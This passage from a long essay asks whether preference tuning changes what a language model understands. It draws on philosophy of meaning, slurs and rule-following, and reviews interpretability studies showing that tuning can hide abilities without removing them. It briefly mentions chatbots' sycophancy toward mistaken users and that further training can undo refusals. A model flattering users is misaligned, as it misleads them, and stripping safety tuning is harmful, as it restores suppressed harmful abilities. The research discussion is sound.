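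They then trained two copies of one model with DPO, one to answer quickly and the other to work in steps. Adding only the head of ΔW to the base model produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while adding only the tail had very little effect. When they combined the head from one copy with the tail from the other, the combined model behaved like the copy that supplied the head. But a model that could learn only through the head performed much worse than a fully trained one, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

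So the visible effect was concentrated, but the change itself was fairly spread out. The researchers measured this spread with an "effective rank", which would be 1 if a single piece made up the whole change and 64 if all the pieces were equally strong. In the run they followed most closely, it was 43.6 early in training and 42.0 at the end. They trained small add-on matrices and kept the original weights frozen, so full tuning may behave differently.

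None of these studies tested whether the model's representation of any word had changed. To find out, researchers would have to examine the weights and internal states behind harmful content in particular.

### An argument from selection

Philosophers have asked the more basic question of whether anything inside a language model is about the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer both castaways itself. It can write "coconut" in the right places but has never come across a coconut, so its messages seem to be about nothing.

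In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that tuning can give a language model what the octopus lacks.

1. An internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses it for that information, and selection kept the state because it carried it.
2. People who live in the world wrote the training text, so a model's states can carry information about the world through that text.
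3. Tuning that rewards accurate answers keeps states because they track the facts.
4. Such tuning can therefore give states content, meaning something that they are about, and the words they produce share in that content.

The appeal to selection explains how a state can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot be wrong about it. Hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood, and that history makes pumping their function, so a heart can fail at it. Some cells in the visual cortex likewise have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent the world when an optical illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there.

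Coelho Mollo and Millière find the same structure in a simplified case of DPO. Judges compare pairs of replies only on how true they are, and training favours whatever in the model helps produce the truer ones. A reply therefore succeeds by matching the world, rather than by matching the next token as in pretraining. The model can have this function and still sometimes be wrong, just as a heart has the function of pumping even when it fails to pump. It also doesn't matter that the model's link to the world runs through other people, since most people who can think about enriched uranium have never been near any.

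Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more cautiously that pretraining can sometimes do the same. Researchers trained a small network only to predict moves in the board game Othello, and found that it kept track of the board internally. When the researchers changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the network's internal state, its predicted moves changed to match. But Othello has strict rules and most text does not, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains.

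The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that tuning is too marginal a procedure to make the difference between having content and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content has little to do with how impressive a system is, since many simple organisms have states with content. They also say they are not arguing that models understand anything. Content doesn't require understanding, since an edge-detecting cell represents edges without knowing what an edge is.

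They imagine two models with identical weights. One was pretrained and then tuned, while the other reached those weights through pretraining alone, by an extraordinary coincidence. On their account, the states that get their content from tuning in the first model lack that content in the second. Yet the two models would define "bomb" in the same words and make the same mistakes about bath bombs. If this is right, tuning can change what a state is about without affecting any of the five abilities that make up conceptual competence.

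Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sees this as a reason to reject the account. Developers constantly copy and modify models, so some copies would have meaning and others would not, depending on their copying history. Ordinary copies may be less of a problem than Søgaard suggests, because a copy of a tuned model also has its weights because of the original's tuning. This reply does not cover the coincidental twin, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the twin differs from the tuned model.

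### Harm or disapproval

Coelho Mollo and Millière think ratings for harmlessness also connect a model to the world, since avoiding harm requires sensitivity to a reply's possible consequences. But the raters never see those consequences, so tuning penalises a harmless reply they dislike just as it does a dangerous one.

Accuracy has the same problem outside the simplified case, because real raters can reward only what seems true to them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) describes sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree even with users who are wrong, as a natural side effect of training on raters' preferences.

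A defender could answer that raters disapprove of bomb-making instructions because bombs hurt people. A full explanation of why tuning kept a state would then include harm, much as an explanation of how someone came to think about uranium would include uranium. This is a good answer when raters' disapproval follows harm, which is not always the case.

| Reply | Harmful? | Would raters object? |
|---|---|---|
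| A courteous answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine | Yes | Only if they spot the error |
| A historian's quotation of "Boche" in an account of wartime propaganda | No | Some might |
| Directions for killing a computer process | No | Only if they misread the verb |

Cases like these could tell the two possibilities apart. Researchers would look for an internal state that leads to refusals, check whether it responds to the wrong dose or to the historian's quotation, and then alter it, as in the Othello experiment, to confirm that the model relies on it. They could also tune several copies of one base model on the same replies, using ratings from a different group for each copy, with one group that objected to mild swearing. The state should respond to the same replies in every copy if it tracks harm, but to different replies depending on the group if it tracks disapproval.

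Even then, the state might track neither. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. For example, tuning might favour a state that responds to a mixture of violent vocabulary and an impatient tone.

Until someone runs such tests, the safer guess is that the model tracks disapproval, because that is what the training signal measures. The difference between disapproval and harm matters more for weapons than for slurs. A bomb injures people whatever anyone thinks of it, but if social rules are part of what a slur means, a model that tracked a community's disapproval of "Boche" would have learned something about the word.

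### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, denies that the selection theory applies to language models at all. The theory became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for how well they fed and escaped danger, whereas tuning selects models for producing adequate language. On Cojocariu's account, the models' selection history therefore "borrows its world-connection from human raters" and gives the models no such connection of their own.

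The uranium example answers part of this objection, because people also rely on others for contact with the world. But someone who learned about uranium from books has had direct contact with many other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their post that a model's complete dependence on other people's contact is a substantial difference from the biological case.

The difference shows in how errors are corrected. An animal that mistakes a predator for a rock may be eaten, whatever other animals believe, but a model that makes a mistake its raters share will be rewarded for it. Some newer training avoids this problem by using a program to check mathematical answers, or by rewarding a robot for picking up a cup. Cojocariu's objection is weaker for such training but just as strong for harmlessness ratings, which record only opinions about text.

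### Meaning without a speaker

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the conclusion for a different reason in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a speaker called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge Sita's statement false, although her listeners could easily have interpreted her words in a way that made them true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. The intention need not be conscious; it is enough that her thought about the animal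 explains her choice of word.

They give several reasons why a language model cannot have even this much. It receives text as tokens that often do not match whole words. It encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. And in their view it learns only to predict tokens, even during tuning. They say that when a chatbot's output seems meaningful, readers are supplying "ersatz meaning", as someone might on seeing a sentence that an ant had traced in the sand.

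The claim about "bat" holds only for the word's initial vector. Stone and Stojnić explain that later layers recompute a word's vector from its context. For "racket", training pushes the vector one way when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and another way when the nearby words are ones like "din" and "banging". They cite strong evidence that models distinguish word senses this way. The description of tuning is also too simple, because RLHF scores whole replies.

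Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights, so the meanings seem to make no difference to what the model learns. This argument is more persuasive for pretraining than for tuning. If "here is how to build a bomb" introduced a cake recipe in English*, raters who spoke it would have no reason to object. Their ratings could match those of English speakers only if raters ignored what the replies meant.

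Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack the relevant intentions, but deny that meaning requires them. If someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake, the sentence is false, so it must mean something. They argue that meaning depends on which word the speaker's language system selected and whether that word has the right history of use. Their account can also explain the case of Sita's bat, since she selected the word for the animal. A chatbot selects words that it acquired from people's use of them, so its words have their ordinary meanings, much as a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules.

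The slip of the tongue is a strong counterexample to the idea that a word gets its meaning only from the speaker's intention. But if Stone and Stojnić are right, a base model's words already have their ordinary meanings. "Boche" in its output is a hostile word for Germans even before tuning, which changes only how often the word appears. Their defence of meaning therefore does not support the view that tuning changes what a model's words are about.

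If the critics are right, tuning cannot change what the model's words are about either. On Cojocariu's view, ratings never connect a model to actual bombs, and no test conducted in language could show such a connection. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, "Boche" means nothing in a chatbot's output, whether the chatbot is tuned or not. But neither conclusion settles whether tuning affects conceptual competence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people often gain true beliefs by reading chatbots' output as if it had meaning. Tuning could still make a model better or worse at telling a historian's quotation of "Boche" from an insult, and anyone who relied on its answers would notice.

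## The view that rules of use are part of what some words mean

The views described so far all allow a distinction between what a model understands and what it says. Slurs make this distinction harder to maintain. A person who knew that "Boche" referred to Germans, but did not know that it was an insult, would not properly know the word. If knowing a word includes knowing the rules for using it, raters who penalise a chatbot for calling someone a Boche may be teaching it something about the word itself.

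A chatbot's never writing a slur would be poor evidence that it had learned the rule against using it. Someone who has never heard of "Boche" will never say it, while a bigot may know which words are off limits and use them for that reason. Whether a model trained never to write a slur has gained, lost or kept competence depends on what a competent speaker has to know, and philosophers of language disagree about that.

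### Why the offence is hard to place

The simplest theory is that a slur has an insulting meaning, so that "Otto is a Boche" means that Otto is German and contemptible for it. In *Inflammatory Language*, Lepore (2024) argues that the offence does not behave like any familiar kind of meaning. His examples use a fictional slur from the Harry Potter books, but they work equally well with "Boche".

The insult in "Boche" does not seem to be part of how the word describes Otto, because "Otto is not a Boche" is just as rude about Germans as "Otto is a Boche." The insult also does not behave like a presupposition, which a sentence and its denial both take for granted. "John has quit smoking" and "John has not quit smoking" both presuppose that he used to smoke, but an if-clause can cancel that presupposition. "If John used to smoke, then he quit" leaves open whether he ever smoked, whereas "If Germans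 are contemptible, then Otto is a Boche" is still offensive.

A third possibility is that a slur works like "but", which signals a contrast in "tall but fast". One objection is that calling John tall but fast and then denying any contrast would sound confused, while saying "I love Boches!" sounds offensive but makes perfect sense.

Quotation causes the most trouble for this view. Quoting a word normally suspends its meaning, so saying that "ouch" has four letters does not express pain. Yet a slur can offend an audience even when the speaker is only counting its letters. When the *New York Times* ran an essay that spelled out a racial slur, the editors put a warning above it.

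### A taboo on the word

In 2013 Lepore and the philosopher Luvell Anderson proposed that slurs offend because they are prohibited words. People who know of the prohibition take offence when someone breaks it. The prohibition covers every occurrence of the word, so putting "not" in front of the word or quotation marks around it makes no difference.

On this account, a competent speaker needs to know whom "Boche" refers to and that the word is taboo, but the taboo is a social fact about the word, not part of its meaning. A base model could learn both from text in which people avoid slurs, blank out their letters and apologise for them. Training it never to write the word would then make it obey the taboo without changing its competence. If the base model had missed the taboo, training might teach it that one fact. The taboo also covers quotation, so a historian who quoted "Boche" in a lesson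 would be breaking it, and a chatbot that refused to do so would be following it strictly.

Lepore now rejects this account, partly because many taboos produce no such offence. People once avoided naming the devil for fear of summoning him, but his name did not become a slur. The Russian Empire banned Polish and Ukrainian in the nineteenth century without turning their words into insults. Lepore also thinks the account reverses cause and effect, since people seem to prohibit slurs because they are offensive.

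The same objection applies to a chatbot that has learned only that slurs are prohibited. A company might also forbid its chatbot to name a competitor. If the model treated the competitor's name and "Boche" exactly alike, it would have missed what is special about a slur.

### What the word commits a speaker to

Dummett used "Boche" in 1973 to illustrate a different idea, that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it allows. Mühlebach (2021), in *Neopragmatist Inferentialism and the Meaning of Derogatory Terms*, sets out his two rules:

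- From "x is German", infer "x is a Boche".
- From "x is a Boche", infer "x is cruel".

The first rule gives the grounds for applying the word and the second gives the consequences. Together they lead from "Otto is German" to "Otto is cruel". Neither sentence contains "Boche", but speakers could not infer the second from the first without the word. Logicians call such an addition to a language a non-conservative extension. The word "and" is harmless by comparison. It lets a speaker combine two claims, but anything that follows from the combination already followed from the two claims. Dummett thought people should reject "Boche" because its consequences go beyond its grounds.

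The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a general theory of meaning, inferentialism, on this idea. In his account, people who make assertions take on commitments, and others keep score of them. Someone who says that New York is west of Paris is also committed to Paris being east of New York, and must give reasons if challenged. Some inferences hold only by default. For example, a speaker may conclude that a dry, well-made match will light when struck, but not if it is extremely cold. Actions can also clash with commitments, as in Mühlebach's example of hugging someone warmly just after calling her a Boche.

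Timothy Williamson objected that people who would never infer cruelty from nationality still understand the word, writing that "we find racist and xenophobic abuse offensive because we understand it". Mühlebach replies that understanding a word requires knowing which inferences its community allows, while using it means endorsing them. A listener can know that a speaker who uses the word is committed to the claim that Germans are cruel, and still think the claim is false.

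This reply distinguishes understanding a word from being willing to use it. On Mühlebach's account, a tuned model that never writes "Boche" could still understand the word completely, provided tuning has not damaged its ability to work out what a French speaker of 1916 was claiming by using it.

Mühlebach adds that understanding comes in degrees. She imagines a British boy, Sebastian, complaining after the First World War that there are too many Boches in town. His friends may gather that he is being rude about somebody, but they understand the word poorly because they cannot tell whether it mocks Germans for cruelty or for their looks. A chatbot that can only call "Boche" an offensive term for Germans understands it about as poorly as they do. Asking the chatbot what the word accused Germans of would test its understanding better than asking whether the word is acceptable.

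Mühlebach also revises Dummett's first rule. His pattern suits words that speakers once took for neutral descriptions, such as some older English names for Asian people, and only later recognized as having demeaning consequences. Speakers know from the start that an openly hostile word makes an accusation, so the grounds for calling someone a Boche include "x is likely to be cruel" as well as "x is German". In her view, most such words apply to nobody, because the claims built into them are false.

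Even so, a bigot can use the word wrongly by bigots' own standards. A Frenchman who called a Dane a Boche, knowing that he was a Dane, would have made a mistake about the word as well as a moral one. Mühlebach distinguishes this semantic standard from the moral and factual standard by which others reject the word altogether. Raters who penalise every insulting use of "Boche" apply only the second standard. They mark down "that Dane is a Boche" and "that German is a Boche" alike, so their choices contain no information about which people the word is used for. A model has to learn that elsewhere, presumably in pretraining.

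According to Mühlebach, more or less competent speakers know that society places strict limits on openly hostile words. A model might still learn of those limits from penalties in its ratings, and it would then know about as much as Sebastian's friends do.

### Sounds and spellings

Lepore's present view, developed with Una Stojnić, is that a slur offends because its standard articulations, meaning its usual sounds and spellings, call up ugly associations wherever they occur, even inside quotation marks. Unrelated words can also offend if they sound or look like a slur. Speakers have largely given up an English adverb that resembles a racial slur, although the two have different origins. An ordinary Mandarin word for "that" has caused similar trouble in a language class, even though the speaker had said beforehand which word was coming.

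One Chinese name for the Yao people has a single pronunciation but two written forms, one with a component that means "person" and another with a component that means "beast". Only the second is offensive. The word and its meaning are the same in both, so Lepore concludes that the spelling must be responsible for the offense. Conversely, when a newspaper prints a slur with two letters missing, readers still know which word somebody shouted, but it stings less.

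If Lepore and Stojnić are right, "Boche" may mean the same as "German", and a competent speaker need not know of any accusation of cruelty. A model trained never to write the word would then lose no competence. For slurs, surface output would be the right target for training because it does the harm, and a separate program that blocked the spelling would work just as well.

Lepore's best evidence against the inferential account is that people can use a slur and deny the insult without contradicting themselves. An inferentialist can treat "Otto is a Boche, but a lovely man" as an exception to a default inference, just as a struck match may not light in the cold. "Otto is a Boche, but Germans are no crueller than anyone else" is harder to explain, because it denies the general claim. Mühlebach could answer that a speaker's commitments depend on the community's rules, so listeners may hold him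 to the insult whatever he adds. But she would still need to explain why the sentence does not sound contradictory.

The inferential account better explains the difference between two slurs for the same group. Mühlebach notes that two English slurs for Black people have different histories, one tied to violence and the other to condescension. A speaker who knows both words knows this difference. Lepore can count the difference among the associations each spelling calls up, but he treats those associations as too open-ended to be a meaning.

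The three accounts therefore judge the same chatbot differently.

| What the chatbot does | Taboo | Inferential role | Articulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to quote "Boche" in a history lesson | Obeys the rule | May understand the word fully | Avoids the sting and may understand the word fully |
| Calls the word offensive but cannot say what it accused Germans of | Knows enough | Understands it poorly | Knows enough |
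| Thinks a hostile speaker in 1916 could properly have called a Dane a Boche | Misunderstands the word | Misunderstands the word | Misunderstands the word |

Only the mistake about the Dane counts against the chatbot on every account. A penalty for writing "Boche" could not directly cause or correct that mistake.

### Why "bomb" is different

Raters would penalise bomb-making instructions just as much if the reply were in French or only called the bomb "the device". The ban applies to what a reply enables someone to do. Someone who had never heard of the ban would still know what a bomb is.

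The ban on helping people build bombs is not part of what "bomb" means. An inferentialist might disagree, since Brandom counts actions among the moves that a claim can call for. "That is a bomb" gives people a reason to leave the building, and perhaps "this would be a bomb" gives them a reason not to help build it. But an army engineer who teaches recruits to build bombs is not misusing the word, and a model could stop refusing to give such instructions and understand "bomb" exactly as before. A model that learned to avoid the word would have learned the wrong rule, whereas with a slur, avoiding the word is close to what the raters wanted.

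### Many rules fit the same corrections

A further problem is whether ratings can teach a rule at all. Wittgenstein posed a version of it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to continue number series and asks him to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way.

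The pupil's answers up to 1000 do not prove him wrong, because any finite list of numbers fits many formulas. The series 2, 4, 6 fits 2n, but for any value of c it also fits

f(n) = 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

The added term is zero when n is 1, 2 or 3. If c is 0, the next number is 8, and if c is 1, it is 14. A teacher who confirms that the fourth number is 8 rules out every value of c except 0 in this formula, but multiplying the added term by (n − 4) produces a new family of formulas that fit all four numbers.

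Ratings leave the same kind of gap. Suppose raters penalised 1,000 replies that each insulted a German by calling him a Boche. At least three rules would explain every penalty.

| Rule | A historian quotes "Boche" | A reply says Germans are born cruel | A reply insults Danes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never write "Boche" | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Never insult Germans | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
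| Never insult people for their nationality | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If the raters later approved some historians' quotations, that would eliminate the first rule but not the rule "Never write 'Boche' except in answers about history".

A network's design and pretraining make it far more likely to learn some of these rules than others, just as most pupils who are taught to add two write 1002 after 1000. To find out which rule a tuned model has learned, researchers have to test it on new cases, including quotations and slurs that the insulted group has reclaimed.

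Wittgenstein was asking what makes 1002 the correct number, which no such experiment could answer. Having the right formula in mind is not enough, because someone who consults a rule must also know how to apply it, as Sambrotta (2023) explains in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*. If that takes another rule, the series of rules never ends. Developers who write down principles for their chatbots face the same difficulty. The rule "Do not use slurs except in quotation" does not settle whether a character's lines in a new short story count as quotation, and an extra rule about fiction would need interpreting too.

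### Regularity and answerability

Brandom responds by first rejecting two theories, which Sambrotta (2026) summarises in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. "Regulism" is the idea that following a rule always means consulting an explicit rule, which leads to the endless series. "Regularism" is the idea that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. But every sequence of behaviour is regular in some way. A pupil who writes 2, 4, 6, 14 fits the formula above with c set to 1, so on this theory he cannot have made a mistake. Brandom objects that regularism leaves no room for a difference between what people do and what they ought to do.

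A British driver who drifts to the right has broken a rule, and other people may demand an explanation, whereas nobody can criticise a planet for leaving its orbit, even though it conforms to the law of gravity. For Brandom, being bound by a rule requires taking part in a practice where people treat what others say and do as right or wrong. A speaker in such a practice must defend what she says or take it back if someone challenges her.

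### Whether feedback creates a norm

Rating-based tuning looks rather like such a practice, since people judge a model's replies and the model changes. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that the resemblance is real. They hold that the raters' preferences and the reward model trained on them determine what a chatbot ought to say, and that negative feedback is a form of "sanctioning" in Brandom's sense. They extend this to tuning in which AI models rate one another with no people involved.

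Arai and Tsugawa accept that the whole process also has a purely physical description. To reconcile that description with one in terms of norms, they borrow a distinction between inside and outside points of view from work that draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An outside observer sees that cars regularly stop at red lights, while a driver sees a red light as a reason to stop. They think the norms of conversation between people and chatbots can be viewed in both ways.

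One difficulty is that raters can be wrong, as Bai and colleagues' raters were when they chose replies with dead web links. If the raters' preferences determined what was correct, those replies would have been correct. Arai and Tsugawa could answer that the practice also includes users, who click on the links and complain. But then the wider practice determines what is correct, and ratings are only a fallible sample of it.

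The idea that feedback is enough has a more basic problem. An email spam filter also receives feedback. When a user marks a message as "not spam", the filter adjusts its weights and treats similar messages differently, but nobody concludes that it has joined a practice or owes the user an explanation. Arai and Tsugawa might reply that a spam filter makes no claims, whereas a chatbot produces sentences that people can challenge. That difference is relevant, but it has nothing to do with feedback, and a base model produces such sentences too.

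Sambrotta's commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" takes the opposite side, as does the article itself. On this view, RLHF introduces a kind of correction, but the model still acquires statistical patterns. Adults who correct a child treat her as having committed herself to something that she must now defend or withdraw, whereas raters do not treat a model this way. The model's replies are therefore simulations of assertions, which Sambrotta proposes to call "degenerate speech acts".

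The contrast between statistics and norms supports this argument less than Sambrotta suggests. A neuroscientist could describe a child's learning entirely in terms of changing connections between cells, and nobody would infer that the child follows no rules. Children also don't understand correction as correction at first. A two-year-old changes what she says in response to her parents' reactions well before she can defend a claim. Other philosophers have suggested that chatbots are at a similar halfway stage. Sambrotta rejects the comparison, arguing that models respond to a different kind of norm, one about which words go together. That describes pretraining fairly well, but raters compare whole replies and may reject one because it is false or insulting.

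Sambrotta's point about answerability is stronger. Raters compare two texts without asking the model to defend the losing reply or giving it a chance to object that they have misread it. This leaves out the kind of exchange a child starts by asking "Why can't I say that?" Chatbots can ask and answer such questions in conversation, but the ratings do not require it.

### Sanctions without suffering

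Part of the dispute is about what counts as a sanction. In the 2023 paper, Sambrotta wrote that we could hold a model responsible only if we could train it by penalising its mistakes and it could appreciate a penalty as a punishment. Tuning seems to meet the first condition, but Sambrotta thought machines fail the second because they cannot suffer. The philosopher Ulf Hlobil gave a related argument at a 2025 conference in Zürich, *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism*. He held that an AI system cannot genuinely follow norms unless its nature sets a standard of well-being for it, and he relied partly on the idea that AI is not subject to punishment.

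Ryan Simonelli argued at the same conference that concepts do not require sentience, the capacity for conscious awareness. His article *Sapience without Sentience* appeared in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy* in 2026. "Sapience" is Brandom's word for conceptual understanding. According to the organisers' summary of his talk, Simonelli holds that training on linguistic data alone is enough to master inferences, so we should credit language models with concepts. His argument starts from a strong form of inferentialism, on which any concept, even one like "red", consists entirely of inferential relations.

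If Simonelli is right, a model's inability to suffer would not prevent it from grasping what "Boche" commits a speaker to. Whether a low score is a real punishment would not matter for this either. Critics can dispute his starting point. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for example, deny that relations between concepts are enough to give a model's outputs meaning. Bahareh Izadi, another speaker in Zürich, argued that taking part in the exchange of reasons also requires recognising others as authorities who can hold one to account, which she thinks models cannot do.

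### Responding to a norm and owning it

Leighton (2026) takes a middle position in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishing norm-sensitivity, the ability to track norms and adjust to them, from norm-responsibility, the recognition that one is bound by them. Leighton credits RLHF with producing norm-sensitivity. Raters prefer replies that admit mistakes, so a chatbot that has named Sydney as Australia's capital will usually apologise when a user points out that the capital is Canberra. But the chatbot may repeat the mistake in a new conversation, and Leighton concludes from this that it never took back a claim of its own.

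The example has two weaknesses. First, it concerns a correction within one conversation, which normally leaves the model's weights unchanged. Corrections during tuning change the weights, so their effects last across conversations. Second, forgetting is a poor test of responsibility, since a man with amnesia can sincerely withdraw a claim and repeat it the next day. Leighton's more general point does not depend on memory, because a system that stored every correction might still treat its past statements as information about what it had said, not as commitments.

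Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for signs of such an obligation in one answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments, then rephrased the issue in more moral terms and stipulated a research finding that conflicted with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and talked about revising its position, but did not clearly withdraw anything. One answer from one model cannot support a general conclusion. The method is still useful because it tests whether a model withdraws the claims that depended on a contradicted premise, which is better evidence of commitment than an apology.

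Readers may treat a chatbot as committed to what it says even if it is not. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Brandom's idea of scorekeeping, the tracking of speakers' commitments, and argues that a model's output can lead people to keep score although the model does not. If a chatbot calls Otto a Boche, Otto will probably take it as an insult and may demand an apology from the company. Raters therefore have good reason to penalise the reply, whether or not anyone is committed to what it says.

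### From correction to rule-following

For a model to follow its raters' rule, their corrections must change how it handles cases that no rater saw, and the change must match what the rule requires. Experiments can check both conditions. A model that meets them might still only conform to the rule. To show more, it would have to use the rule as a standard, for example by recognising a breach in its own earlier reply, explaining what was wrong with it, and judging other speakers in the same way. A model that does all this reliably does much more than a spam filter does. Whether it is also answerable in Brandom's sense depends partly on how people treat it, and at present they hold the developer responsible.

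Conceptual competence, meaning the five abilities, requires less than answerability. A historian who has never used the word "Boche" can know what a French speaker in 1916 was committed to by calling someone one. Sambrotta would reply that she can know this only because she is answerable for her own claims, and that good performance by a machine could never prove that it understands. But performance is enough to show whether tuning has changed the five abilities. If a base model can explain why the Frenchman was wrong to call a Dane a Boche and the tuned model cannot, the tuned model has become worse at sorting cases under the word, whether or not anyone could hold either model to its explanation.

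## Does a tuned model still know what it declines to say?

A chatbot's refusal to answer does not show whether it has lost the relevant knowledge, so researchers have read and altered models' internal states before and after tuning.

### Directions and probes

At each layer, a model's internal state is a list of numbers, often several thousand, which researchers treat as a point in space. They look for a direction in that space, meaning a line along which one property varies. A simple way to find one is to feed the model two sets of texts and subtract one average state from the other:

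d = (average state for harmful requests) − (average state for harmless requests)

If each state had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the direction d would be (4, 0). Harm would then show only in the first number. To classify a new text, a probe multiplies each number in the text's state by the matching number in d and adds the results. A request with the state (4, 7) scores 16, and one with the state (2, 7) scores 8. The two averages score 20 and 4. With a threshold halfway between them, at 12, the probe would class only the first request as harmful.

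An accurate probe does not prove that the model has learned anything about harm. In an exploratory report on how harmfulness develops in the open model Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace built probes for seven kinds of harm and tested them on new requests of the same kinds. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a harmful request above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. Harmful requests contain telltale words, and even a random network turns different words into different states, so a probe can tell them apart. When the researchers had the test requests rewritten in different words, the early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8.

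A probe may also pick up real information that the model never uses. To find out, researchers can steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the internal state while the model is working:

new state = h + λ · d

If pushing the model towards "true" makes it call false statements true, its answers depend on that direction. Pushing too hard in any direction produces nonsense, so a careful study also checks that the model still writes fluently.

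### Tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of what tuning does inside a network. They trained very small models to count how often letters such as *a* and *b* occurred in a string, then trained them further to count only *b*. In some versions of the new data, *b* always occurred one more time than *a*, so a model could find the answer by counting *a* and adding one.

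Some of these networks seemed to lose the ability to count *a*. But when Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the networks counted *a* well again and got worse at counting *b*. Probes could usually still read the number of *a*'s from the networks' internal states. The researchers called the added part a wrapper, a small change that sits on top of an old ability and hides it. When the second round of training changed the weights in larger steps than usual, it sometimes altered the underlying computation as well.

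The researchers then trained small story-writing language models to stop writing plot twists. After gentle training, probes could still detect twists in the models' internal states nearly as well as before. The researchers also trained one of these models to write twists again and compared it with a control model that had never seen any. Both started with twists in 12 per cent of their stories. After 300 steps, the retrained model had reached 81 per cent and the control 44 per cent. The control took 3,000 steps to reach 81 per cent. Further training can also undo a chatbot's refusals.

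This is good evidence that a model can stop doing something without losing the ability to do it. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because Jain and colleagues deliberately gave their counting networks a shortcut that used the old skill, and training on raters' choices may not offer such an easy one.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for something similar in GPT-2 Medium, an older and fairly small language model. Each layer of the model contains 4,096 neurons of the kind they studied. Such a neuron responds when the internal state matches a certain pattern, and then adds a vector to the state:

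contribution of neuron i = mᵢ · vᵢ

Here mᵢ is the strength of the response, which varies with the text, and vᵢ is a fixed set of weights that makes some words more likely and others less.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and it classified new comments with 94 per cent accuracy. They then identified the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Several of these made swear words or insults more likely. The probe's direction also affected what the model wrote. Subtracting it from the model's final state lowered the average toxicity of the text from 0.453 to 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1.

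The researchers next tuned the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208. Before tuning, the model's most likely continuation of the word "Holy" was a swear word. Afterwards it was "cow", and the swear word ranked fourth. The weights had barely changed, and the vectors of the toxic neurons were nearly identical. Those neurons responded less because many small changes elsewhere had moved the model's internal state away from the patterns that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had left the ability to write toxic text in place but bypassed it.

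Lee later worked with Yang, Sondej and colleagues on *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which found this explanation incomplete. They studied GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. In each untuned model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons were the main cause of the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it. It reproduced 24 per cent in GPT-2 and only about 2.5 per cent in Gemma. In Llama, DPO reduced toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, while changing these neurons alone reduced it to 0.488.

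The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half now pushed the model towards toxic text less than before, while the others pushed it more, so the net reduction was modest. Some neurons in the first group had vectors that pointed away from toxicity, and these had become more active. When Yang and colleagues copied the new activity of that whole group into the untuned model, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma.

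Both studies found that DPO barely changed the weights, which fits the view that tuning selects among existing abilities. The improvement was spread through the same neurons that do everything else, and did not come from shutting off a small store of bad language. This fits Lin's point that a tuned model has no separate filter.

Neither study provides much evidence about whether the model understands slurs. Lee and colleagues produced the toxic half of each pair by steering the model with their own probe, so no rater judged whether a text was insulting. The words closest to the probes' directions were mostly obscenities. A model could swear less without any change in its ability to tell a man who shouts "Boche" from a teacher who explains the word.

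### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

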